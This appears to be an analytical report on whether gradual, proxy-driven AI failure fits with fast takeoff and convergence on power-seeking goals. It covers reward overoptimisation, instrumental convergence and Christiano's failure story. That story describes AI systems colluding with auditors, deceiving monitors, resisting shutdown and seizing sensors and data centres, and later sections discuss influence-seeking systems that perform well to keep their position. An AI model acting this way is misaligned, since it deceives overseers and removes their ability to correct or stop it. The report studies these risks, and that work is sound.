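# Are gradual proxy-driven failure and convergence on consequentialist goals compatible with a fast AI takeoff?

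## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Researchers disagree about what would happen if nobody solved this problem and the systems kept growing more capable. Some expect people to lose control slowly, as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that are very good at raising measurable numbers. In this view, the numbers become worse measures of what people care about, and eventually nobody can reverse the process. Others think this picture is too slow and too mild. They expect AI progress to move faster than any such drift, and they expect the systems that decide the outcome to be ones that plan ahead and seek power, because power helps with almost any plan.

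Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, described the slow picture in 2019, in the first part of a post called "What failure looks like". This report calls it the Get What You Measure account. In it, humans lose control as ever stronger optimisation serves easily measured stand-ins for what they want. Christiano thought alignment techniques would most likely succeed, and was writing about the case where they fail. Sam Clarke found the first part of the post nebulous, so in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) he tried to work out why people could not simply reverse the damage.

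The rival picture, whose best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines a claim about speed with a claim about what AI systems will aim at. The second claim, the convergence thesis, is that capable AI systems with different origins tend towards consequentialist goals (defined below) and the pursuit of power. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave a short economic argument for it in a comment under Clarke's post. She argued that anyone who wants money, political influence or military advantage gets large returns from a system that can plan over long periods on open-ended problems, so there are strong incentives to build such systems, even if in the long run they destroy everything people value. This argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Someone can accept the convergence thesis and expect slow progress, or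 reject it and expect very fast progress, though people who accept it often expect fast progress too.

### Four terms

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn might track their exam marks, and a city that wants safe streets might count reported crimes. Reported crime falls when there is less crime, but also when officers discourage people from reporting it. Clarke mentions CompStat, the New York police's management system based on crime statistics, as a case where people tampered with the measurements and eventually got caught.

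The harm an imperfect proxy does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. If a charity drafts five appeal letters and keeps the one that brings in the most money, it will probably end up with a clear and moving letter. If it tests five million variants, keeps the winners and varies those again, it will find whatever wording brings in the most money, and that wording may well mislead the reader. The charity's purpose and its proxy (donations this month) are the same in both cases, but the second search is much larger. The definition doesn't depend on how long the search takes, so testing five million variants applies the same pressure whether a department does it over decades or a computer does it over a weekend.

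A consequentialist system chooses actions by their expected effects on future states of the world. The term has no ethical meaning here, unlike in the moral theory of the same name. A car's satnav is a modest example, since it compares routes by predicted arrival time and picks another when a road closes. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because it only reacts to the current temperature. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes a spectrum that starts at the thermostat, passes through one that also controls the windows intelligently, and ends near the utility maximiser, an idealised agent that ranks all outcomes on one scale and always takes the best available action. Full maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system, including humans, falls short of it. A system can push towards an outcome in many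 circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Much of the argument over convergence is therefore about how far along the spectrum capable systems will be.

A consequentialist system can aim at a proxy. A satnav, for example, uses arrival time as a stand-in for a good journey, and may send the driver down a farm track to save forty seconds. The two sides of the dispute can therefore be describing the same kind of machine. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this difficulty in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). He argued that a policing system would need reasoning about as general as a human's to keep reported crime low by stopping surveys from revealing its failures, against inventive human opposition. A system with that ability, he said, looks like the ordinary misaligned agent of other AI-risk arguments. Christiano replied that he had never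 meant to distinguish the two. The systems in his account understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals, while the people proceed by trial and error because they select among systems whose workings they do not understand. Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument, though he still doubted how such systems would generalise from their training. After this exchange, "proxy-driven versus consequentialist" is a poor summary of the disagreement, which is now over which goals the systems end up with and how events then unfold.

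Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Humanity would be like a man under a guardianship he cannot end, who may live comfortably while somebody else decides where he lives. Clarke notes that AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in the Get What You Measure account, so the outcome is catastrophic only if the loss of control is lasting. A bad government that voters can remove does not count as disempowerment, and neither does a harmful algorithm that a company can switch off.

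### What "takeoff speed" bundles together

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the competing definitions. Its author wrote it after being confused to find that people arguing for fast or slow takeoff meant quite different things by those terms. The definitions mix at least three properties: how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps, and whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest.

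In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs solely by how long a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to vastly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. AI Impacts observes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The length of a takeoff also depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, measured from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another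 year. The takeoff to superhuman AI would therefore last up to about four years if measured from the 20 per cent point, or at most one year if measured from the 100 per cent point.

Progress is continuous if it follows its earlier trend. Katja Grace of AI Impacts defined a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above the level expected from past progress, and she measured its size in years. If a new model reaches a level that the old trend would have reached twenty years later, that is a twenty-year discontinuity. The weakness of this definition is that the result depends on which trend is chosen. Someone who extrapolated eighteenth-century progress in 1800 would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution, so a century of fairly steady industrial growth might count as a discontinuity.

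Views of takeoff also differ on how concentrated it would be. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or "foom", a single AI quickly reaches a level that the rest of the world cannot control. In the original version, it does this by repeatedly improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson objected that one project, or a small set of projects, was unlikely to get that far ahead. He expected explosive growth spread across many parties, and argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. The catalogue therefore puts "slow" in quotation marks when it lists his position under "slow" takeoff.

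Christiano's own test, from 2018, uses world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense. The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

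*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* has a calculation that shows what the test picks up. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 100 and let AI output triple every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
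| 5 | 300 | 400 |

The economy nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. The one-year doubling follows immediately, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 12.5. Over the four years before that, the economy has grown by only about an eighth, plus whatever humans added. Christiano's test classifies that takeoff as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth curve. The result depends on how steep the curve is and how early AI shows up in the economy, and the test does not detect jumps.

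So a takeoff can be both continuous and short. If the research ability of AI systems doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year, yet no single week brings a gain of more than about 17 per cent. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how something like this might happen: once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its staff, it can multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and if those AI workers do AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no jumps at the scale of a millimetre but is still too steep to ski down safely. The distinction also matters for reading Christiano, because Clarke places the Get What You Measure account in worlds without discontinuous progress, which excludes jumps but does not by itself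 exclude a one-year takeoff.

From here on, "fast takeoff" means a takeoff that lasts months to about two years, with or without a jump and with any number of projects taking part. Bostrom would have called most such takeoffs moderate. They could count as fast or slow on Christiano's test, because weaker AI might already have doubled the economy over four years before any system reached human-level research ability.

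### Calendar time, subjective time and loss of control

Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking and work gets done. Two years is a short time for a parliament but may be a long subjective time for a population of AI systems. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from smarter-than-human AI, puts the switching speed of transistors at ten million times the firing rate of neurons or more, and notes that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do. Switching speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks, but even if we cautiously assume that a system reasons only fifty times as fast as a person, it gets through fifty years of human reasoning in one calendar year.

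The conversion has limits because crops, clinical trials and elections keep to the calendar however fast anybody thinks about them. A hundred thousand AI workers running for a year also cannot always do what one worker could do in a hundred thousand years, since some steps have to wait for others. Tobias Baumann, who defined soft takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world economy rises, also allowed for measuring economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, and political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. The choice of measure could matter a good deal for the Get What You Measure account, because the search for actions that raise a number might run almost entirely on subjective time, while voters probably would not get used to automated ministries at that pace.

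How fast capabilities grow is also separate from how fast humans lose control. AI could improve over two decades, come to run power grids and armies during that time, and then disempower humanity in a week. In the sections that follow, "abrupt takeover" means disempowerment within days to months through deliberate action by AI systems. Alternatively, laboratories could build vastly superhuman systems within a year, and courts, firms and ministries could hand over their decisions piecemeal during the next ten years. The systems' goals don't determine how quickly humans lose control in either case. A system that seeks power might find it safest to be patient and do legal business, and systems that pursue only a badly chosen proxy might fail together in an afternoon.

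Christiano does not tie gradual loss of control to slow progress. In his exchange with Ngo, he said that change is "accelerating radically" and that the world might not invest heavily in alignment until five to ten years before a singularity, the point at which AI-driven growth becomes explosive. He presented Get What You Measure as describing the time before that point, and he allowed that the quiet decline might ultimately turn into something abrupt. Critics who say that the future will be faster than Christiano thinks are partly disputing a timeline he did not propose.

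The remaining term, "compatible", covers two questions. The first is whether strong optimisation of proxies can still cause humans to lose control in a takeoff of a year or two, perhaps inside a single laboratory. The second is whether such a takeoff leaves time for the course of events that Christiano described, in which AI spreads widely through the economy, people really do get richer for a while, and educated opinion is divided over whether anything is wrong. The mechanism could still operate in a takeoff too fast for any of these events.

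## How does optimising measurable proxies lead to loss of human control?

Christiano's argument starts with the fact that goals are easier to pursue when progress can be measured quickly and easily. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob and search it for the message most likely to persuade him. Neither method helps much if the aim is for Bob to work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The answer won't arrive for years, if at all, so trial and error gets no useful feedback. This difference between goals existed before computers, and the remaining five steps of the argument describe what happens when AI makes it much larger.

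### From a wider gap to blocked reform

Machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try far more strategies, as when the charity tests millions of appeal letters instead of five. Once a system has a good model of Bob, it can use computing power to score millions of messages in hardly any calendar time. The same system could help Bob think about Alice's policies, but nobody can score a million explanations by whether they lead to a better society thirty years later.

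Firms, governments and people all have a mixture of aims, and Christiano thinks those with easily measured aims then do better and end up controlling more resources. He told Ngo that he wasn't assuming fiercer competition. Ordinary competition is enough if AI makes some goals much easier to reach and others only a little easier. This step takes calendar time, because a firm has to win customers from its rivals and a party has to wait for an election.

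For a while, people keep the proxies useful by changing a measure or banning the trick that distorts it when they notice that it no longer tracks what it used to. For example, a police force that catches its officers discouraging victims from reporting crimes can survey households instead of relying on reported crime. These fixes also take calendar time, because the harm has to become visible and people have to agree on what caused it.

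Patching the proxies eventually becomes too complex for humans. When most of the economy consists of automated systems responding to one another, people can no longer work out what a bad figure means or what a new rule would do. They hand that job to machines too, which they choose by trial and error using measurable results. The search for better proxies then depends on a proxy itself. How soon this happens depends on how far the systems have outgrown people's ability to check them, so more optimisation brings it closer even if only a few months have passed.

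In the last step, the systems themselves oppose attempts at reform. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to keep its regulatory costs down. The system will find good arguments against an expensive inspection regime, even if it has no general hostility to inspectors. Christiano imagines millions of optimisers with simple goals like this one, whose combined effect is to resist any major reform. Reform requires hearings, votes and court cases, while the systems can oppose it just by optimising more. A country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. The systems are also good at creating the appearance of prosperity, so many people would sincerely doubt that anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that control had been lost.

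Calendar time therefore matters mainly because it gives organisations time to compete, which spreads the problem, and gives people time to attempt fixes, which delay the failure. So a world with less time for fixes is not obviously safer.

### How much optimisation can a proxy take?

In the standard way of training chatbots, a company collects human judgements about which of two answers is better and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score is a proxy for human approval. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this proxy diverges from its target when a system pushes the score very high. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models,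 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they optimised against the smaller models and measured how the true reward changed.

One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen answers drift from what the model would normally write. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

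R = d(a − bd)

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Gao and colleagues guessed this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

This example uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, made-up values that keep the arithmetic simple. The model's average reward before any selection is zero.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True reward |
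|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | −0.49 |

Ten answers bring most of the available gain, and the true reward peaks at about 150. After that, the proxy score keeps climbing while the true reward falls. At 24 million answers the gain is gone, and the user would have done just as well with the first answer the model wrote. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond what the experiment tested, so they illustrate the formula and aren't experimental findings.

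The formula does not include calendar time. A person writing five drafts a day would need about thirteen thousand years to reach 24 million, and a data centre producing a million answers a second would need 24 seconds, but both would end up at the same point on the curve.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking the answer with the top score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse among the answers that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will score length highly, and strong optimisation will find answers far longer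 than any in that data, where the extra words no longer help. They think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

More capable models did not make the problem worse in this experiment. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment compared only two model sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for systems that can.

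Later work has mostly found the same rise followed by a decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied training methods that use human preferences directly, with no separate reward model. The formula d(a − b log d), which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also described these methods well. Rafailov and colleagues tried to patch one known flaw by adding a correction for length, but this did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs.

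This curve does not apply to every proxy, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems with checkable answers, where more sampling keeps helping if correct answers, rather than scoring errors, dominate among the very highest scores. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is therefore probably a much safer target than a voter's reported satisfaction.

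Better feedback also pushes the turning point further out, but slowly. In the reinforcement-learning version of the formula, collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation adds b × d × ln k to the final reward, provided a and b stay the same across rounds. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates that the gain a given amount of feedback can support grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence the system is allowed. The paper's experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2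 per cent of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment barely separates the two, but it does rule out much faster growth, such as growth in proportion to M.

If the square-root law is right, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. Optimisation can increase a system's KL divergence as fast as its computers run, while the supply of comparisons is limited by how fast people can make them. A laboratory can have other AI systems make the comparisons, but their judgements are also a proxy.

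None of these experiments involves loss of control. A chatbot that writes bloated answers does nothing to stop its owner from replacing it. The curve supports the claim that proxies diverge from their targets under enough optimisation pressure, but the later claims, that patching becomes too hard and that systems resist reform, need other support.

### When must a proxy fail?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), model a state of the world mathematically as a list of features, such as how much happiness and how much beauty it contains. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each feature has a minimum value, and the proxy counts only some of the features. They prove that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.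 This is because the optimiser can raise the score a bit more by taking resources from any uncounted feature that is still above its minimum.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), gives an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The optimiser starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where true utility is 6. Spare resources let it raise x to 3.58 without lowering y, which brings true utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. True utility is back to 6 at x = 4 and y = 2, and the optimiser stops at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is 4.25. True utility rises and then falls, as in the language-model experiments, but here the cause is a trade-off rather than errors in a learned score.

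Pushing the features a proxy omits to their minimum values is disastrous only if those minimums are low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness, which requires, roughly, that the feasible states above any given level of utility do not extend without limit in any direction. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is some omitted feature for which a low enough minimum lets the optimiser push true utility down to that level and keep it there.

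Neth thinks this is the wrong condition. It does not guarantee that utility falls, because the floors may not be low enough. In his example, someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, finishes at 4.25 and is better off. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He prefers a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some uncounted feature is above its floor today and that every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started.

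The argument depends mostly on Actual Balance, which seems plausible in cases such as health or research, where Neth's example is a department that maximises its publication count until the papers are worthless. Someone who thinks enough wealth could make up for the loss of anything the proxy leaves out will reject it. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there, so it fits a decline over a century as well as one over a weekend. According to a summary by Aouad and colleagues, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that an agent that optimises an objective over a large enough space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

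Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best state by constantly changing which features the proxy counts. Neth points out that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. He suggests that people instead optimise the best proxy they have, stop when life seems to be getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only that people can tell whether life is getting better or worse and that the systems do not resist being switched off.

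### A story in which the patches work for years

Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021) describes a world that follows something like this rule and still loses control. "Outer" means that the failure comes from what training rewards, not from systems secretly learning some other goal.

AI systems in the story run factories, manage investments, and design weapons and new AI systems. People soon stop being able to judge a factory design or an investment argument for themselves, so they judge by results, such as whether shareholders get their money and whether cities survive simulated wars. In some early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. In another, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything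 looks fine from outside.

People fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalise the adviser when they later discover a fraud, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The fixes work, and the systems learn to avoid anything humans will eventually discover and dislike. Meanwhile people get healthier and richer. They could still shut everything down, though no country could do so alone without giving up its military position. After a while the monitoring is as hard to understand as what it monitors. Some automated monitors always report that nothing is wrong, and others always report a danger they cannot explain in terms a human would follow, so people stop listening to both.

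Eventually the systems take over the sensors. They seize data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere. Each system has then achieved the goal it learned in training, which was to produce an outcome that looks good in hindsight.

Christiano did not present this as his main forecast. He said that in the story alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent, the outcome is worse, and systems learning the wrong goal is a surprisingly small problem. He guessed that the story was at around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these. He considered the assumption that systems faithfully extend the goals of their training one of the least realistic parts. If they learned something else, he thought, they would conspire against humans much earlier. He also expected people to have a long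 subjective time to work on the problem and to make far more progress than they do in the story.

A commenter asked why the safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano replied that they do, and that it wasn't clear whether this would change the main course of events. This is probably the story's weakest point, because it assumes, without giving a detailed reason, that AI systems become good enough at research to transform industry and weapons while their help with alignment never catches up.

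### Objections and replies

The LessWrong user grue_slinky argues from historical precedent in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a large class of optimisation problems solvable for the first time. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The algorithm worked very well on other problems and helped to create the field of operations research.

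The precedent supports an important part of Christiano's account, in which people notice absurd results and patch or abandon the proxy. It is weaker evidence about the later steps, because Dantzig could see that the plan was absurd before he ate any of it, and no one was trying to keep the vinegar in it. A closer precedent would be a case where experts could not tell a good plan from a bad one and somebody powerful gained from the confusion. Finance has had such cases, and they have usually ended in a crash that people recovered from, which gives some support to both sides.

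Ngo similarly argued that a claim that AI will end in catastrophe needs strong evidence, because new technologies usually do more good than harm and people tend to stop the clearly harmful uses. He added that someone could have written a comparable warning centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano answered that muscle power serves any long-term goal about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve goals close to what its training rewards much better than it serves other goals.

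Ngo also doubted that institutions feel much pressure to chase numbers. Politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, and he would have liked them to try harder. The largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves. Firms that chase revenue growth at any cost often go bankrupt, while those that chase sustainable growth survive. Christiano replied that long-run survival and profit are easy to measure too. Successful firms, he said, use the smooth connection between their short-term numbers and these long-term ones.

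Ngo's other worry about institutions was that millions of optimisers with different simple goals would mostly cancel each other out. Christiano's remarks on his 2021 story contain a partial answer. The AI systems in the story compete constantly, for example when two burger chains' marketing systems fight over the same customers. But many of them would score well in a world where humans are deceived about how things are going, so together they can push towards such a world even without a deal between them.

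In their exchange, Ngo distinguished the feedback used to train a system from the feedback people use to decide whether to keep it in service. Training feedback has to be cheap because training uses so much of it. The second kind can be thousands of times more expensive, and whole academic disciplines might spend years studying what the most powerful systems do. A system that has never trained on those studies has had no practice at fooling the researchers. People could also select systems by their long-run results, keeping the ones that look best after a year, but Ngo thought this selection would be very weak. Nearly all human optimisation comes from deliberate design plus quick trial and error over days or weeks.

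The best-of-n formula gives a rough idea of how weak this selection is. A ministry that runs ten systems for a year and keeps the best one has applied best-of-ten selection, which is still on the rising part of the curve in the worked example. At one round a year, such selection would take a long time to do much damage. Any strong pressure on a proxy therefore has to come from training.

Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap between training and deployment to be small, because developers want systems that perform well when deployed and will make training resemble deployment as closely as they can. He thought a training set of ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans was realistic. Developers could also train a model to predict the results of expensive evaluations, then optimise against its predictions. If training already works for tasks lasting from a second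 to a month, it covers about six orders of magnitude in duration, and extending it from a month to two years adds only about one more.

Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about generalisation, meaning what a system does in situations unlike its training. Ngo expected a system trained to follow instructions to learn something like "do what the human wants", because it would constantly encounter human intentions, whereas for much of its training it would have no concept of a reward and would be bad at fooling people. Christiano thought that "do what the human would rate highly" fits the same training data at least as well, and that models were already picking up quirks in how people label and evaluate their answers. He asked Ngo to imagine a system trained on people's verdicts after one week, in a world where systems are selected on verdicts after one year and people care about verdicts after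 a hundred years. A system could pass the one-year test and still go wrong long before the hundredth year.

Neither of them claimed to know whether systems would generalise well. When arguing with pessimists, Christiano put the chance of some good generalisation, if people really try, at at least 25 or 50 per cent, and with optimists he put it at no more than 50 or 75 per cent. He worried more that testing cannot settle the matter, because a system that aims at high ratings produces good results for as long as anyone is checking, and so does a system with an unrelated goal that performs well to keep its position.

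## Why might different AI systems converge on consequentialist goals?

People who accept the convergence thesis expect most capable systems to end up seeking power, largely regardless of what their developers trained them to do. The thesis combines three claims that need separate evidence.

Convergence of means is the claim that power, including money, computing resources and staying switched on, is useful for most goals. Convergence of form is the claim that capable systems come to choose actions by their consequences. Convergence of ends is the claim that these systems come to have the same goals.

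Power can be useful to a system that never seeks it. A thermostat would keep a house at 20 degrees more reliably if it could stop people from unplugging it, but it doesn't choose actions by their consequences, so it does nothing to stop them. The fact that the same means would help many systems therefore doesn't mean that those systems will all choose actions by their consequences. Systems that do choose this way can still have different goals, as a chess program and a satnav do. Their goals can also conflict even when they need the same means, like those of two generals fighting over a hill they both need.

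Convergence in means and form would be enough for a catastrophe. If several systems plan far ahead and human control interferes with all of their plans, it hardly matters that one aims to prove theorems and another to sell burgers.

### Power as a means to most goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and stop people from changing their goals, unless their designers took special care to prevent this. Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving many final goals in many situations. Critics replied that this reasoning attributes human instincts to machines.

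Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the question mathematically. They modeled an agent using Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent picks an action, moves to another state and collects the reward attached to it. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

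Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to state A, where it stays permanently. Going right lets it choose to settle in B, C or D. Only the end state counts, and the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that going right is optimal is 3/4. With m end states on the left and k on the right, that probability is k/(m + k). If the only end state on the left is being switched off, and the agent keeps running in a thousand end states on the right, the probability is 1,000/1,001.

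The theorem doesn't depend on the rewards being drawn independently. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 lands on A in six of these and somewhere on the right in the other 18. More generally, if an assignment makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that makes right the better choice, so left can never be better in a majority of the assignments. This works because the right-hand branch contains a copy of the left-hand one as well as additional states. Turner and colleagues require this kind of symmetry of an environment, and by "most reward functions" they mean most of the rearrangements of any given one.

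The paper defines the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there on average across many goals, excluding the reward for the state itself. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent in A can expect 0.5, while an agent at the junction can expect 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. Going right therefore seeks power and is also optimal for most goals. This isn't true in every environment. The paper includes one where seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions, because power depends on the mean payoff across goals, and a few very high payoffs can raise the mean.

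The most important case here is shutdown. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, which closes off thousands of situations the player could otherwise have reached. If we keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with an arbitrary reward function, the optimal policy will usually still avoid the ghosts. Turner and colleagues extrapolate that a real agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could.

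This extrapolation depends on several assumptions, including that the agent is patient. If the agent cares only about its next step, it compares one state on the left with one on the right, and it is equally likely to prefer either. The shutdown result covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so we can infer little from it about a system whose goal is to finish a spreadsheet by five o'clock.

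The odds also depend on how the modeller describes the world. If the modeller splits A into three states, according to whether the switch-off happens on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and gives each its own reward, there are three end states on each side. The odds are then even, although nothing about the agent or its situation has changed. Developers also don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They add that nobody formally understands when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. Some ways of gaining options, such as learning a second language, don't take any from other people.

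In his paper "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis. He found that a rational agent with randomly drawn desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. The last bias agrees with the fork example. But Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and he concluded that the biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly. The bias against chance might even discourage a system from a risky attempt to seize power.

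Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent is optimal. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency extends to any decision-maker that someone could redirect toward a broad range of goals. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that a system which learns one of the many goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* goes too far in concluding that power-seeking is no longer a hypothesis about future superintelligence because researchers have proved or measured it wherever they currently can. The theorems start with a system that already pursues some goal competently, and then show what it would probably do. They support convergence on means among such systems, but they don't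 establish that systems will be consequentialist planners, which *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, treats as a bedrock assumption of takeover arguments.

### Influence-seekers in training

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how training could produce such systems without anyone intending it. He uses "influence-seeking" for behaviour that preserves or expands a system's own power, including by performing well for its overseers. Machine learning searches through an enormous number of possible policies and keeps the ones that score well. If progress continues, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach particular goals. If one of them seeks influence, it will score well on any training objective, because scoring well gets developers to keep it and give it more to do.

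The training score therefore can't distinguish an influence-seeker from a system with the goals its developers intended. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, of which 10 are capable influence-seekers, 40 are capable and faithful, and 950 are useless. Training removes the useless ones, which raises the share of influence-seekers from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, but there are still four faithful policies for each influence-seeker. Selection on score alone doesn't change that ratio, so the argument needs another reason to expect many influence-seekers at the start.

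Christiano suggests that influence-seekers may be more common among possible policies than those with the intended goal, because influence is a means to many different goals while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also suggests that training could produce few influence-seekers, because it gradually modifies policies that already work. A system might come to do roughly the right thing while it's still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to improve its score, and then keep doing it.

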